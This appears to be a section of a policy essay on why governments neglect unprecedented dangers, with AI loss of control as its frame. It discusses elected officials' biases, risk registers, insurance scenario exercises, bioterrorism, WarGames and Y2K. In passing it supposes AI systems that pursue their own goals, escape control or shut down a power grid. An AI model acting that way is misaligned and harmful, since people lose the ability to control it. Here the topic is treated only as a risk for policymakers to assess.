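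When the United States reformed Social Security in 1983, the program's main fund was months from running short, so doing nothing would have caused a crisis before the next election. This makes the reform a less impressive example of foresight than it may seem. Still, politicians used the emergency to pass some changes with distant effects, including a higher retirement age that began to take effect only around 2000. An AI incident that forced a government to act could create a similar opening for longer-term measures, if officials had them ready.

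### Can institutions lengthen horizons?

Some countries have set up bodies to represent the interests of people too young to vote or not yet born. Finland's Committee for the Future, which began in 1993, is a permanent committee of 17 members of parliament. In each parliamentary term it responds to a government report on long-term issues, which gives politicians a regular occasion to discuss problems that will not decide an election. However, the committee handles few bills and controls no budget, and its members depend on the same voters as their colleagues.

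A 2015 law created the post of Future Generations Commissioner in Wales. The commissioner serves for seven years, longer than a term of the Welsh parliament, and reviews how public bodies plan for the long term. Those bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them for good reason. In 2019 the Welsh government canceled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister also objected to the cost, so it is hard to know how much the commissioner influenced the decision.

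There is little evidence that either body has increased spending on prevention. Governments can also easily get rid of such bodies, and a government with little interest in the long term has little reason to keep an official who criticizes it for that. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but did not replace the commissioner when the first term ended in 2006. Hungary created a similar post in 2008 and merged it into its general ombudsman's office a few years later.

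The Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees* lists poor data and dysfunctional institutions as possible causes of short-term thinking, alongside elections and psychology. A commissioner can do little about the lack of data on how AI systems will behave, but a state institute that tests models can do more if it keeps its staff and funding when ministers change.

Dedicated funding may protect prevention better than advice does. Finland pays for emergency stocks of fuel, grain and medical supplies mainly with an energy levy that goes into a fund outside the ordinary budget. When Covid-19 arrived, the country had masks in storage, though many were old. A levy on AI developers could pay for safety tests in the same way. But Finland built its reserves for wartime shortages, so its success doesn't show that a country would do the same for an unprecedented danger.

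### What if powerful AI is only a few years away?

Short terms of office hinder prevention most when the harm is decades away. In late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by about 2030. Others expected full automation of human work only around 2040, or thought organizations would adapt so slowly that the effects would come much later than the technology.

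Even a danger expected as soon as 2030 gives different officials different incentives. The current American presidential term ends in January 2029, so a president could leave the danger to a successor. A senator elected in the November 2026 midterms will still be in office in 2030.

In the worked example, a self-interested official with a four-year horizon and a tenth of the credit breaks even on prevention when the yearly chance of disaster reaches almost 6%, instead of 1%. The Delphi study's estimate for a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals is about 17% by 2030. Spread evenly, that is nearly 4% a year, not far below the official's threshold. Pragmatic countermeasures would cut the 17% to 9%.

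If such a catastrophe cost 1,000, as in the example, the countermeasures would save 80 over about five years. An official who got a tenth of the credit would gain 8, still slightly less than the cost of 10. Forecasts of rapid progress therefore remove most of the time-horizon problem, but the credit problem remains. Someone who expects slow progress would put much less of the danger within the next term, and the incentives would be closer to those in the original example.

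If officials expect powerful AI soon, they may also expect its benefits soon. An official who expects faster growth or a military advantage before the next election has more to lose by slowing developers down. Even if powerful AI arrives by 2030, disaster could come later, since people could lose control gradually, or years after such systems come into use.

The length of a term does little to explain why officials would do more about misuse than about loss of control, since the Delphi experts gave both similar chances of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A more likely explanation is that officials can more easily get credit for acting against misuse. Healy and Malhotra note that governments invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that passengers can see the results whenever they fly. Action against misuse can be similarly visible, because prosecutors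 can announce the arrest of a hacker. Politicians have much less to show when a company delays an unsafe model because of a test result.

Researchers could learn more about the effect of short terms by asking officials when they expect powerful AI to arrive. If officials who expect it within their own term still pay little attention to loss of control, short terms are probably not the reason. If hardly any officials expect it that soon, better information about AI would help more than longer terms.

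## Do officials judge risks as other people do?

Most of the evidence on how memory, dread and attackers affect judgments of risk comes from students and members of the public. Officials differ from both groups because parties and voters have selected them, they make decisions for a living, and they have staff who read the details. If holding office removed the biases found in these groups, those biases could not explain how governments treat AI.

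### Experiments on people in office

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens answered a set of decision tasks. In one well-known task, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Half the participants instead read the same options described in terms of deaths: with the first program, 400 people will certainly die, and with the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will.

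*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the results for 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens:

| | Chose the gamble after reading about lives saved | Chose the gamble after reading about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

The change of wording moved legislators by 39 percentage points and citizens by 35, so legislators were no better at seeing through it.

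The study's evidence on sunk costs is less convincing. Participants read that a government had put $500 million into small business loans and got back less than it expected, and that the department in charge wanted another $100 million. Of 382 legislators, 84% agreed to pay, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues concluded that legislators are more prone to keep spending because of money already lost. But the department forecast that the extra money would recover the whole shortfall, so agreeing was sensible for anyone who believed the forecast. Legislators were also slightly less willing to pay when the shortfall was $200 million (81%) than when it was $50 million (86%), though if past losses were influencing them, the larger shortfall should have made them more willing.

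Legislators also stuck more closely than citizens to whichever policy the task presented as the current one. This bias could affect which AI risks governments fund. Governments have had agencies for computer security and biological defense for decades, so officials who favor existing arrangements will keep paying for work on misuse. Far fewer established programs address loss of control, so the same bias would sustain less work on it.

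A fourth task measured patience by asking how large a future return would persuade people to wait two years for it. On the study's scale, legislators wanted 14.3 on average and citizens 14.6. Legislators whose version mentioned an election wanted slightly more than the others (14.65 against 14.00), but the difference could easily be chance. Legislators therefore don't seem to be unusually impatient. If they neglect distant dangers more than voters would like, the incentives of their job are a more likely cause.

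*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2016) found that Dutch members of parliament made inconsistent choices of the kind predicted by prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and odds, but strayed a little less from consistency than other people. What they counted as a loss depended more on votes than on policy. *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* (Vis and Stolwijk) adds that these politicians were less inclined to give very small probabilities too much weight. *How politicians make decisions under risk* likewise found that politicians made inconsistent choices but seemed more rational than students. An official who reads that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance, whether from misuse or loss of control, may thus be less alarmed than a voter would be, and react more in proportion to the risk.

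Unelected officials have biases too. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, whose job was to make impartial decisions from evidence. The staff were influenced by whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and they misread data that conflicted with their political views. *The Biases of Policymakers*, an earlier summary of the work, also reports that sunk costs influenced them. For AI, the misreading may be the most worrying result. Two civil servants who disagree about whether loss of control is science fiction could read the same safety test and both become more confident in their own view. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some biases, which is mildly encouraging because governments rarely leave a large decision to one person.

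In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on politicians, civil servants, military officers or other elites. After a correction for the number of tests, the two groups responded differently in only 19 comparisons, or about 12%.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic result. But after setting aside 23 comparisons, such as placebos and ones without political content, they found that only 28 of the other 139 had a detectable effect on the public and only 30 on elites. This is a problem for the result because two groups will look alike if an experiment influences neither of them. Of the 30 comparisons that affected elites, 19 showed a difference from the public. That share is probably too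 high, since chance helps determine which small studies find an effect, and the same chance exaggerates the gap between the groups.

Elites seem to share the public's psychological biases more consistently than its other responses. Guntermann and Lenz merged similar tests, leaving 90, and then removed those about well-established biases. Their counts imply that elites and the public differed in 27 of the 66 remaining tests but in only 5 of the 24 about known biases, before any correction. These numbers are small, but they fit the individual studies in suggesting that people in office still make ordinary errors of judgment.

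### Have researchers tested memory and dread in officials?

Framing and sunk costs do little to explain AI policy. There is much less research on how memory, dread and attackers affect officials.

Vis and Stolwijk did test availability, with 211 Dutch local politicians and 260 students. Their scenarios involved people causing a nuisance in a town. In one, some participants had to set a budget before they chose a policy, which should have brought costs to mind and made the cheaper option more attractive. Instead, more of them chose the more expensive option, which was extra police. None of the three availability tests worked as expected on either group, so the most likely reason is that the tests were poor, not that politicians are immune to the effect. Vis and Stolwijk had also planned to include two of Tversky and Kahneman's original puzzles, but dropped them after a trial run.

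Another scenario is closer to the AI problem. Some participants estimated the chance of an earthquake in Groningen, a northern province that the Dutch associate with earthquakes. Others estimated the chance of any natural disaster in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. Both politicians and students rated the earthquake as more likely, even though it can't be more likely than a category that includes it. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if they found an AI cyberattack on a hospital easier to believe in than serious harm from AI of any kind.

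The politicians did worse than the students in one respect. They gave a problem with 53 troublemakers no more importance or money than one with 23, although they agreed afterwards that the budgets should differ. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that setting budgets is so routine for politicians that they do it without much thought.

The evidence of availability is stronger in how officials judge voters. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* describes an experiment in which 2,917 local officials in Switzerland predicted the results of two coming referendums in their areas. Those prompted to think about the whole electorate, rather than rely on the opinions that came most easily to mind, were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to predict the majority correctly. The prompt may have worked partly by making officials think harder in general. Still, the result suggests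 that they normally rely on the views they happen to hear, and that a simple instruction can help.

Most research on dread in officials is about nuclear power. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (2008), in *Risk Perception by Politicians and the Public*, surveyed large samples of the public and of local politicians responsible for health and the environment, along with a group of nuclear waste experts. Politicians and the public saw the risks in much the same way, and very differently from the experts. The usual psychometric qualities, such as dread and newness, explained little of how risky either group thought nuclear waste was. Trust and the feeling that the technology interferes with nature explained more. If AI is similar, officials' views on the risk of losing control of it may depend less on how frightening that risk sounds than on whether they trust the companies building AI.

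Finland offers rare evidence linking officials' risk perceptions to a real decision. In July 2010, eight months before the Fukushima accident, its parliament approved licenses for two new nuclear reactors, an issue on which members often ignore party lines. *Dimming Hopes for Nuclear Power* (Huhtala and Remes, 2014) found that members' likelihood of seeing a high accident risk helped predict their votes. This doesn't prove that fear decided votes, since opponents of nuclear power may rate its risks highly because they oppose it.

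Unlike the experiment with the chief executive, none of these studies changed only whether someone intended a harm. The claim that the presence of an attacker distorts officials' judgment therefore still rests on answers from people who are not officials.

### What officials have said about AI

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also to bring benefits such as innovation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most supported government oversight. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats in 2022, but by 2023 a majority of them favored it too.

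The change among Republicans shows that officials' views of a technology can shift within a year without a disaster. The reason for the shift is unclear, because ChatGPT gave people both direct experience of AI and a lot of news about it. The dangers officials expected were mostly extensions of things they already dealt with, as the availability heuristic would predict. But these were also the dangers a town council was most likely to face, so a local official who judged the risks sensibly might have given the same answers.

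These surveys are a poor guide to what a national legislator thinks about loss of control today. The officials answered before AI agents could do a day's skilled work alone and before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and local officials don't regulate AI developers.

### How a risk register can leave out a new danger

Many large governments use formal risk assessment to choose which dangers to address, rather than relying only on individual judgment. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, summarize risk assessment as multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. They point out that this could also be called a kind of risk perception, made systematic by experts. Someone has to identify a hazard before its risk can be calculated, and the rules for identifying hazards can exclude a danger even if every official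 involved is unbiased.

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, call Britain a world leader in assessing all hazards together, from pandemics to space weather. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and place it on a grid. In the 2023 edition, a likelihood below 0.2% scored 1, and scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 began at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%.

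These scores depend on how far ahead officials look. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks criticized the government for looking only two years ahead. The government has since lengthened the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two years for attacks.

An example shows why the period matters. Suppose a flood has a steady 1% chance of happening each year, while a danger from a new technology has a 0.1% chance in the first year, and that chance doubles every year as the technology spreads.

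| Period | Chance of the flood (score) | Chance of the new danger (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0% (3) | 0.3% (2) |
| 5 years | 4.9% (3) | 3.1% (3) |
| 10 years | 9.6% (4) | 72% (5) |

The flood looks far more urgent over two years, but the new danger is much more likely over ten. A government that waited for the new danger's score to rise would lose most of its time to prepare. Assessing risks over a short period barely distorts the ranking of steady hazards, because it lowers all their probabilities together, but it pushes a growing danger down the ranking.

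The demand for evidence can also make loss of control harder to assess than an attack. For attacks, the British method weighs what hostile people intend, what they are capable of and how vulnerable their targets are, which analysts can do even for an attack that has never happened. For accidents and natural hazards, the method relies on data, modeling and expert analysis. Loss of control has no human attacker, so it belongs in the second group, where past events count for more. Even an official with no bias toward attacks, following the rules exactly, could therefore score a new kind of terrorist attack with some confidence but find little basis for scoring an AI system that escapes.

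Past data can also make the worst case too mild. In the 2017 register, officials wrote that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain, a scenario that resembled the 2003 SARS outbreak. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. The same register warned that pandemic influenza, a familiar disease, could kill up to 750,000, so officials had considered a severe pandemic but expected far fewer deaths from an unfamiliar disease.

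The 2023 register did mention AI, but among "chronic" risks, which are long-term problems, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, that it didn't place on the grid. Its examples of AI risks were harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks. The chronic category suits a gradual handover of decisions to AI, but is much less suited to an AI system that shuts down an electricity network in an afternoon.

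The country has some preparation even if such a system is left off the risk grid. The register includes a failure of the national electricity network, and plans for restoring power would help regardless of what caused the failure. But a blackout plan doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether AI developers can control their systems.

### Rehearsals and forecasts

Changing procedures that can exclude new dangers might help governments consider them. Governments can rehearse an event that hasn't happened, as armies do with war games. RAND, an American research organization, has run exercises on loss of control of AI and concluded that governments lack a shared framework for responding to it. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures practices "horizon scanning", which Recchia and Belfield describe as a way of thinking about what may be coming rather than predicting it.

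Officials who rehearse a crisis can discover, for example, that nobody has the authority to disconnect a data center. This is useful to know even if the rehearsal doesn't make them more worried. The imagination experiments on students and tourists tested only whether picturing a danger makes it feel more likely, so they don't measure this benefit.

Governments don't always act on what they learn. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans couldn't cope with a severe one. When Covid-19 arrived, officials had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations. They had imagined a pandemic in detail, so a failure of imagination can't explain the delay.

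Unlike a rehearsal, forecasting can supply the probability that a register needs, and it can do so without a precedent. But forecasters disagree greatly about AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

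Even the experts' 3% comes to about 0.2% in five years if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. That is on the border between the two lowest likelihood scores in the British register. The Delphi panel put the chance of a far less extreme catastrophe, caused by AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17% by 2030, which would score 4. Officials could therefore rank the danger near the bottom or the top of a register, depending on whom they asked and how much harm they asked about.

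The superforecasters' record on AI is also poor. In the same tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason not to treat good forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk as conclusive, though one surprise about mathematics doesn't show that either group is wrong about extinction.

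### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In *Dark Speculation*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Ezell and colleagues (2025), proposes using insurers' skills to assess imagined disasters. The paper calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One group of people would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, the specialists who decide what an insurer should charge, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating this every year would gradually move disasters out of the unimagined category.

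Their model begins with a standard formula from insurance. If N disasters happen in some period and each causes a loss Z, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

When the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many disasters occur, the expected total loss is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. Suppose there are three kinds of disaster, each with a 1% chance per year and a cost of $100 billion. The true expected loss is $3 billion a year. If only one kind has ever happened, an analyst who relies on experience will count $1 billion. An analyst who also imagines a second kind and estimates it correctly will count $2 billion, which is still too low but closer.

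The estimate improves only if the underwriters get the new disaster's probability roughly right. If they gave it a 10% chance, the total would be $11 billion, a worse error than leaving it out. Carpenter and colleagues think the method would also restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters can give an elaborate but implausible story a low probability. They want the underwriters to be independent of the group that develops the scenarios, which should help because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may find it hard to call it unlikely.

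*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) turns the theory into a proposal for the US government, modeled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created that program after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to share the cost of extreme attacks between insurers and the state. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the market have had to answer.

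In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the crash coordinates and assumes cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then work out the property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

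Every year, whether or not terrorism is in the news, the exercise makes hundreds of companies think about an event that none of them remembers. This addresses the problem of fading memory. The exercise also requires someone to write down what a disaster would involve, which may suggest ways to prevent it.

But it asks insurers for the cost of an attack, not its likelihood. People disagree about loss of control mainly because they disagree about how likely it is, and few doubt that a severe case would be expensive. An exact copy of the terrorism program would therefore not address the main dispute, and it couldn't calm exaggerated fears in the way Carpenter and colleagues hope. To do that, the government would have to add the step from *Dark Speculation* in which underwriters estimate probabilities, and they have less experience doing this for AI than for almost anything else they insure.

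Such doubts date back to the start of the terrorism program. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that Lawrence Mirel, then the chief insurance regulator in Washington, DC, called models of terrorism risk inherently unreliable because they tried to quantify human behavior from too little data. Carpenter and colleagues reply that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. The market shows that companies will sell the insurance when the government shares the largest losses, but not that their estimates are accurate, because the United States has had no attack since September 11 on the same scale to test them.

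Another reason for caution is that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still can't check whether their customers are secure, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures on the frequency and size of losses. It would help insurers price common failures but not unprecedented disasters, so the imaginary scenarios would still be necessary.

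Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and could trigger one another. They argue that much of the damage would still take forms that insurers know, such as failed cloud services. This is plausible for an AI system that disables a hospital network, but much less plausible for a gradual loss of control, which might never produce a claim, or for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurers as well.

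Much would also depend on who chose the scenarios. The Treasury's scenarios are all terrorist attacks, as the program's purpose requires. If officials adapted them for AI by having the terrorists use a chatbot, insurers would produce careful estimates for misuse but none for loss of control. The government could avoid this by requiring at least one scenario every year in which nobody intends the harm.

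## Have governments acted only on dangers that had a precedent?

The United States has several times spent a lot on preparing for disasters that had never happened, which is evidence against the idea that officials need a precedent before they act. Between 1983 and 2002 it prepared for terrorists with germ weapons, hackers breaking into military computers, a fault in the way computers stored dates, and asteroids. Nobody intends a software fault or an asteroid impact, so those two cases also test whether governments neglect dangers without an attacker.

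### Germ weapons: a thriller, then anthrax

No terrorist has ever killed thousands of people with a germ. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2001), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a 1984 attack in which a group contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed about a dozen people, but sarin is a chemical and can't spread like an infection. The cult had also tried germ weapons at least nine times. Every attempt failed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998).

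President Bill Clinton nonetheless came to see a germ attack as a leading danger, partly because of Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. In the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton said that Preston's sources had seemed fairly credible. He also recalled a novel about terrorists who shut down telephone networks.

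In April 1998 Clinton met scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, says the meeting happened because Clinton had read the novel. Two months later Clinton asked Congress to pay for the country's first civilian stockpile of vaccines and antidotes against a large attack. Congress provided $51 million to start it (GAO, *Combating Terrorism*, 1999).

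The novel was only one influence. In the interview Clinton also mentioned the Tokyo attack, the bombings in New York and Oklahoma City, the size of the old Soviet weapons programs and advice from people working on the human genome. Clinton might have wanted a stockpile for these reasons even without reading the novel. Clinton also accepted that success would leave nothing to see, and said nobody would be happier if critics could say in 20 years that "Clinton was a kook; nothing happened."

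The contents of the stockpile suggest that vivid worst cases did affect the plan. The health department and its advisers chose four diseases (anthrax, plague, smallpox and tularemia) because these could affect large numbers of people and overwhelm hospitals. But GAO found that the department had not formally assessed which threats were most likely, and that several planned purchases did not match the judgments of the intelligence agencies, which thought terrorists still preferred guns and explosives. Preparing for the worst case can be sensible if it accounts for most of the expected deaths, but the department had no documented analysis showing that it did.

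Some scientists thought fiction had distorted policy. C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses, said of the novel's virus, "No way in hell it would work." MIT Technology Review contrasted the administration's request for about $300 million with the roughly 3 million people who had died of tuberculosis in 1997.

US spending on domestic preparedness for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism rose quickly before any American had died in such an attack. GAO reported that the budget grew by 310% in three years, to about $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2001, which implies a starting point of about $415 million.

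In the weeks after September 11, 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) reports 22 cases and five deaths. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem. *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2007) shows how much the budget changed after the attacks. Its budget figures cover only biological weapons and exclude Project BioShield, a separate fund for buying medical countermeasures.

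| Fiscal year | Federal funding ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 5.0 |
| 2003 | 5.6 |
| 2004 | 6.3 |
| 2005 | 7.0 |
| 2006 | 6.7 |
| 2007 | 6.2 |
| 2008 (requested) | 6.8 |

Fiscal year 2002 began on October 1, 2001, so the jump in spending followed both the hijackings and the anthrax letters, and we can't tell from the budget how much each contributed. Either way, the government prepared for a mass-casualty epidemic because of attacks that were quite unlike one. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but the money also paid for work on smallpox, which does spread that way and which no terrorist has ever used.

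The availability heuristic predicts a surge like this, but it also predicts that spending should fade along with the memory, as flood insurance does within about a decade. Biodefense funding lasted longer, and was still an estimated $5.9 billion in 2013. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts the civilian total at $78.8 billion from 2001 to 2014, including the amount requested for 2014. About 82% of that went to programs that also had other purposes, such as research on infectious diseases, which may have helped them keep their funding after the memory of the letters faded.

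### Hackers: a film and a secret precedent

On June 4, 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. At a White House meeting the next Wednesday, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later, "the problem is much worse than you think."

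After 15 months of studies and memos, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for computer security. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses and set minimum standards for protecting them.

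The danger may have been new to Reagan, but specialists already knew about it. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and browse its files. The NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese communications, so its staff knew that others could do the same to the United States. The directive also continued work begun under an earlier one, PD-24. The film thus prompted Reagan to ask a question that part of the government could already answer.

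Experts helped with both stories. The writers of *WarGames* asked Ware whether a military computer could really be reached over outside telephone lines, and he said that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who worried about germ weapons, reportedly advised Preston on *The Cobra Event*. Fiction can bring an expert's warning to a president who would never read a technical paper, but it can also mislead the president with an implausible virus.

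*WarGames* is about losing control of a machine as well as hacking. In the film, the military has given a computer control of its missiles, and the computer keeps trying to launch them after the teenager wants to stop. Yet the officials in Kaplan's account looked into the hacking. NSDD-145 covers interception and unauthorized access by foreign spies, terrorists and criminals, and contains nothing about computers that act on their own. That fits the idea that attackers get more attention, but the focus also made practical sense, because in 1984 foreign governments were already exploiting electronic systems, while no computer could launch American missiles by itself.

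The film's influence was also brief. Many in Congress disliked giving the NSA authority over private computers, and Representative Jack Brooks got a law passed that overrode the directive. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that the issue then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real intrusions revived it under Clinton, senior officials who had never heard of NSDD-145, or had forgotten it, were shocked that the country was so vulnerable. Large budgets came even later. The annual budget of Cyber Command, which the military created in 2009, grew from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in three years, by which time attacks on companies and governments were routine.

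### How leaders reason from history

When leaders face something new, they often ask which past event it resembles. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this habit in *Analogies at War* (1992), mainly through the 1965 American decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong argued that leaders use an analogy to work out what situation they are in, what is at stake and what they should do. In his view, they also use it to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it is moral and what dangers it would bring.

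President Lyndon Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam with Korea. On this view, a communist North was invading the South, as in 1950, and American troops could stop it, but going too far might bring China into the war. Khong thought the comparison helped explain why Johnson escalated gradually rather than withdrawing or bombing much more heavily. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared the war instead with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, which implied that the Americans would fail too, but he lost the argument.

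Khong argued that leaders use historical analogies to choose policies, not only to justify them afterward, because officials used the same analogies in private, where they had less need to persuade the public. But he also found that they used analogies badly. They tended to choose events that were easy to remember and looked similar on the surface, and then played down evidence that didn't fit. The availability heuristic can thus affect which precedent leaders choose, as well as how likely they think a danger is.

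American officials used an analogy of this kind for cyberattacks. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta (2012) warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water and shut down the power grid. With this comparison, he answered most of Khong's questions. He presented the danger as a surprise attack by an enemy, the stakes as physical destruction and death, and military readiness as a natural response. His department was already spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity.

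Panetta could cite real incidents, such as a virus that had recently disabled more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but none came close to Pearl Harbor. The analogy also did not guarantee action. Congress did not pass a cybersecurity bill that year, even though Panetta urged it to.

Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" through 25 years of American debate. Its meaning hardly changed, and government officials did most to spread it, often without saying who might attack or offering much evidence. During the 2016 presidential election, Russia stole and published emails and spread propaganda through social media, rather than carrying out a physically destructive attack such as derailing trains. Many people have since argued that the analogy focused the country's attention on the wrong threat, and C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl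 Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) calls such doom scenarios "a dangerous distraction".

Officials might have failed to foresee the Russian operation even if no one had used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor." Panetta also described theft and crime as real threats. The fear of attacks on power grids had some basis, since hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015. Other causes may have contributed more to the fear than Pearl Harbor did. In a dissertation that compares cyber conflict with early air power, Reid traces some of it to the difficulty of telling whether another country's cyber operations are offensive or defensive.

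Even a sensible analogy can fit one danger and not another. Clinton explained the policy on germ weapons and hacking with the example of castles, whose moats protected them until attackers built catapults. The lesson was to shorten the time between each new weapon and the defense against it. That lesson works well for AI misuse, where criminals adopt a tool and defenders respond. It is less helpful for loss of control, where the threat comes from the AI system itself rather than an outside attacker.

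### The year 2000 fault

To save expensive memory, programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits. On January 1, 2000, a computer might therefore read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or stop working. The programmers expected their systems to be replaced long before then, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

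The Year 2000 computer fault involved no attacker, and no modern computer had ever been through a change of century. Specialists had pointed out the fault decades earlier, but Congress did not hold its first hearing on it until April 16, 1996. At that time, repairs were estimated to cost $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

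The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K fixes, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). John Koskinen, who led the White House effort, estimated that the rest of the world spent another $100 billion, as Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reported. Other estimates of the worldwide total range from $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate.

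Officials also made the problem hard to ignore. A House subcommittee published quarterly report cards on federal agencies, and the financial regulator acted against brokers who failed to report whether they were ready. On the night itself, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty, the first time this had happened in anticipation of a single hazard.

Because the date was fixed, the usual political incentives favored prevention. Clinton would still be president on January 1, 2000, so he could not leave the problem to a successor, and everyone would know that morning whether an agency had failed. This helps explain why decades of warnings achieved so little until the last four years, when the date was close.

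The Y2K problem had a known date, and it could also be tested in advance. Anyone who doubted the warnings could set a test computer's clock forward and watch what happened. Officials could therefore see the failures in a test, even though no such disaster had happened before.

Companies and other organizations outside the federal government paid more than 90% of the $100 billion, which makes the case weaker evidence of government foresight. A bank that repaired its computers was mainly protecting itself. The government still had to fix its own systems, coordinate industries and press companies to disclose their progress.

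Governments may also have overreacted. The start of 2000 brought hundreds of reported glitches, such as delayed Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. Yet it also reported that tests in late 1999 had put the failure rate for chips built into other equipment at 0.001%, while earlier projections had been 2% to 3%, or 2,000 to 3,000 times as high.

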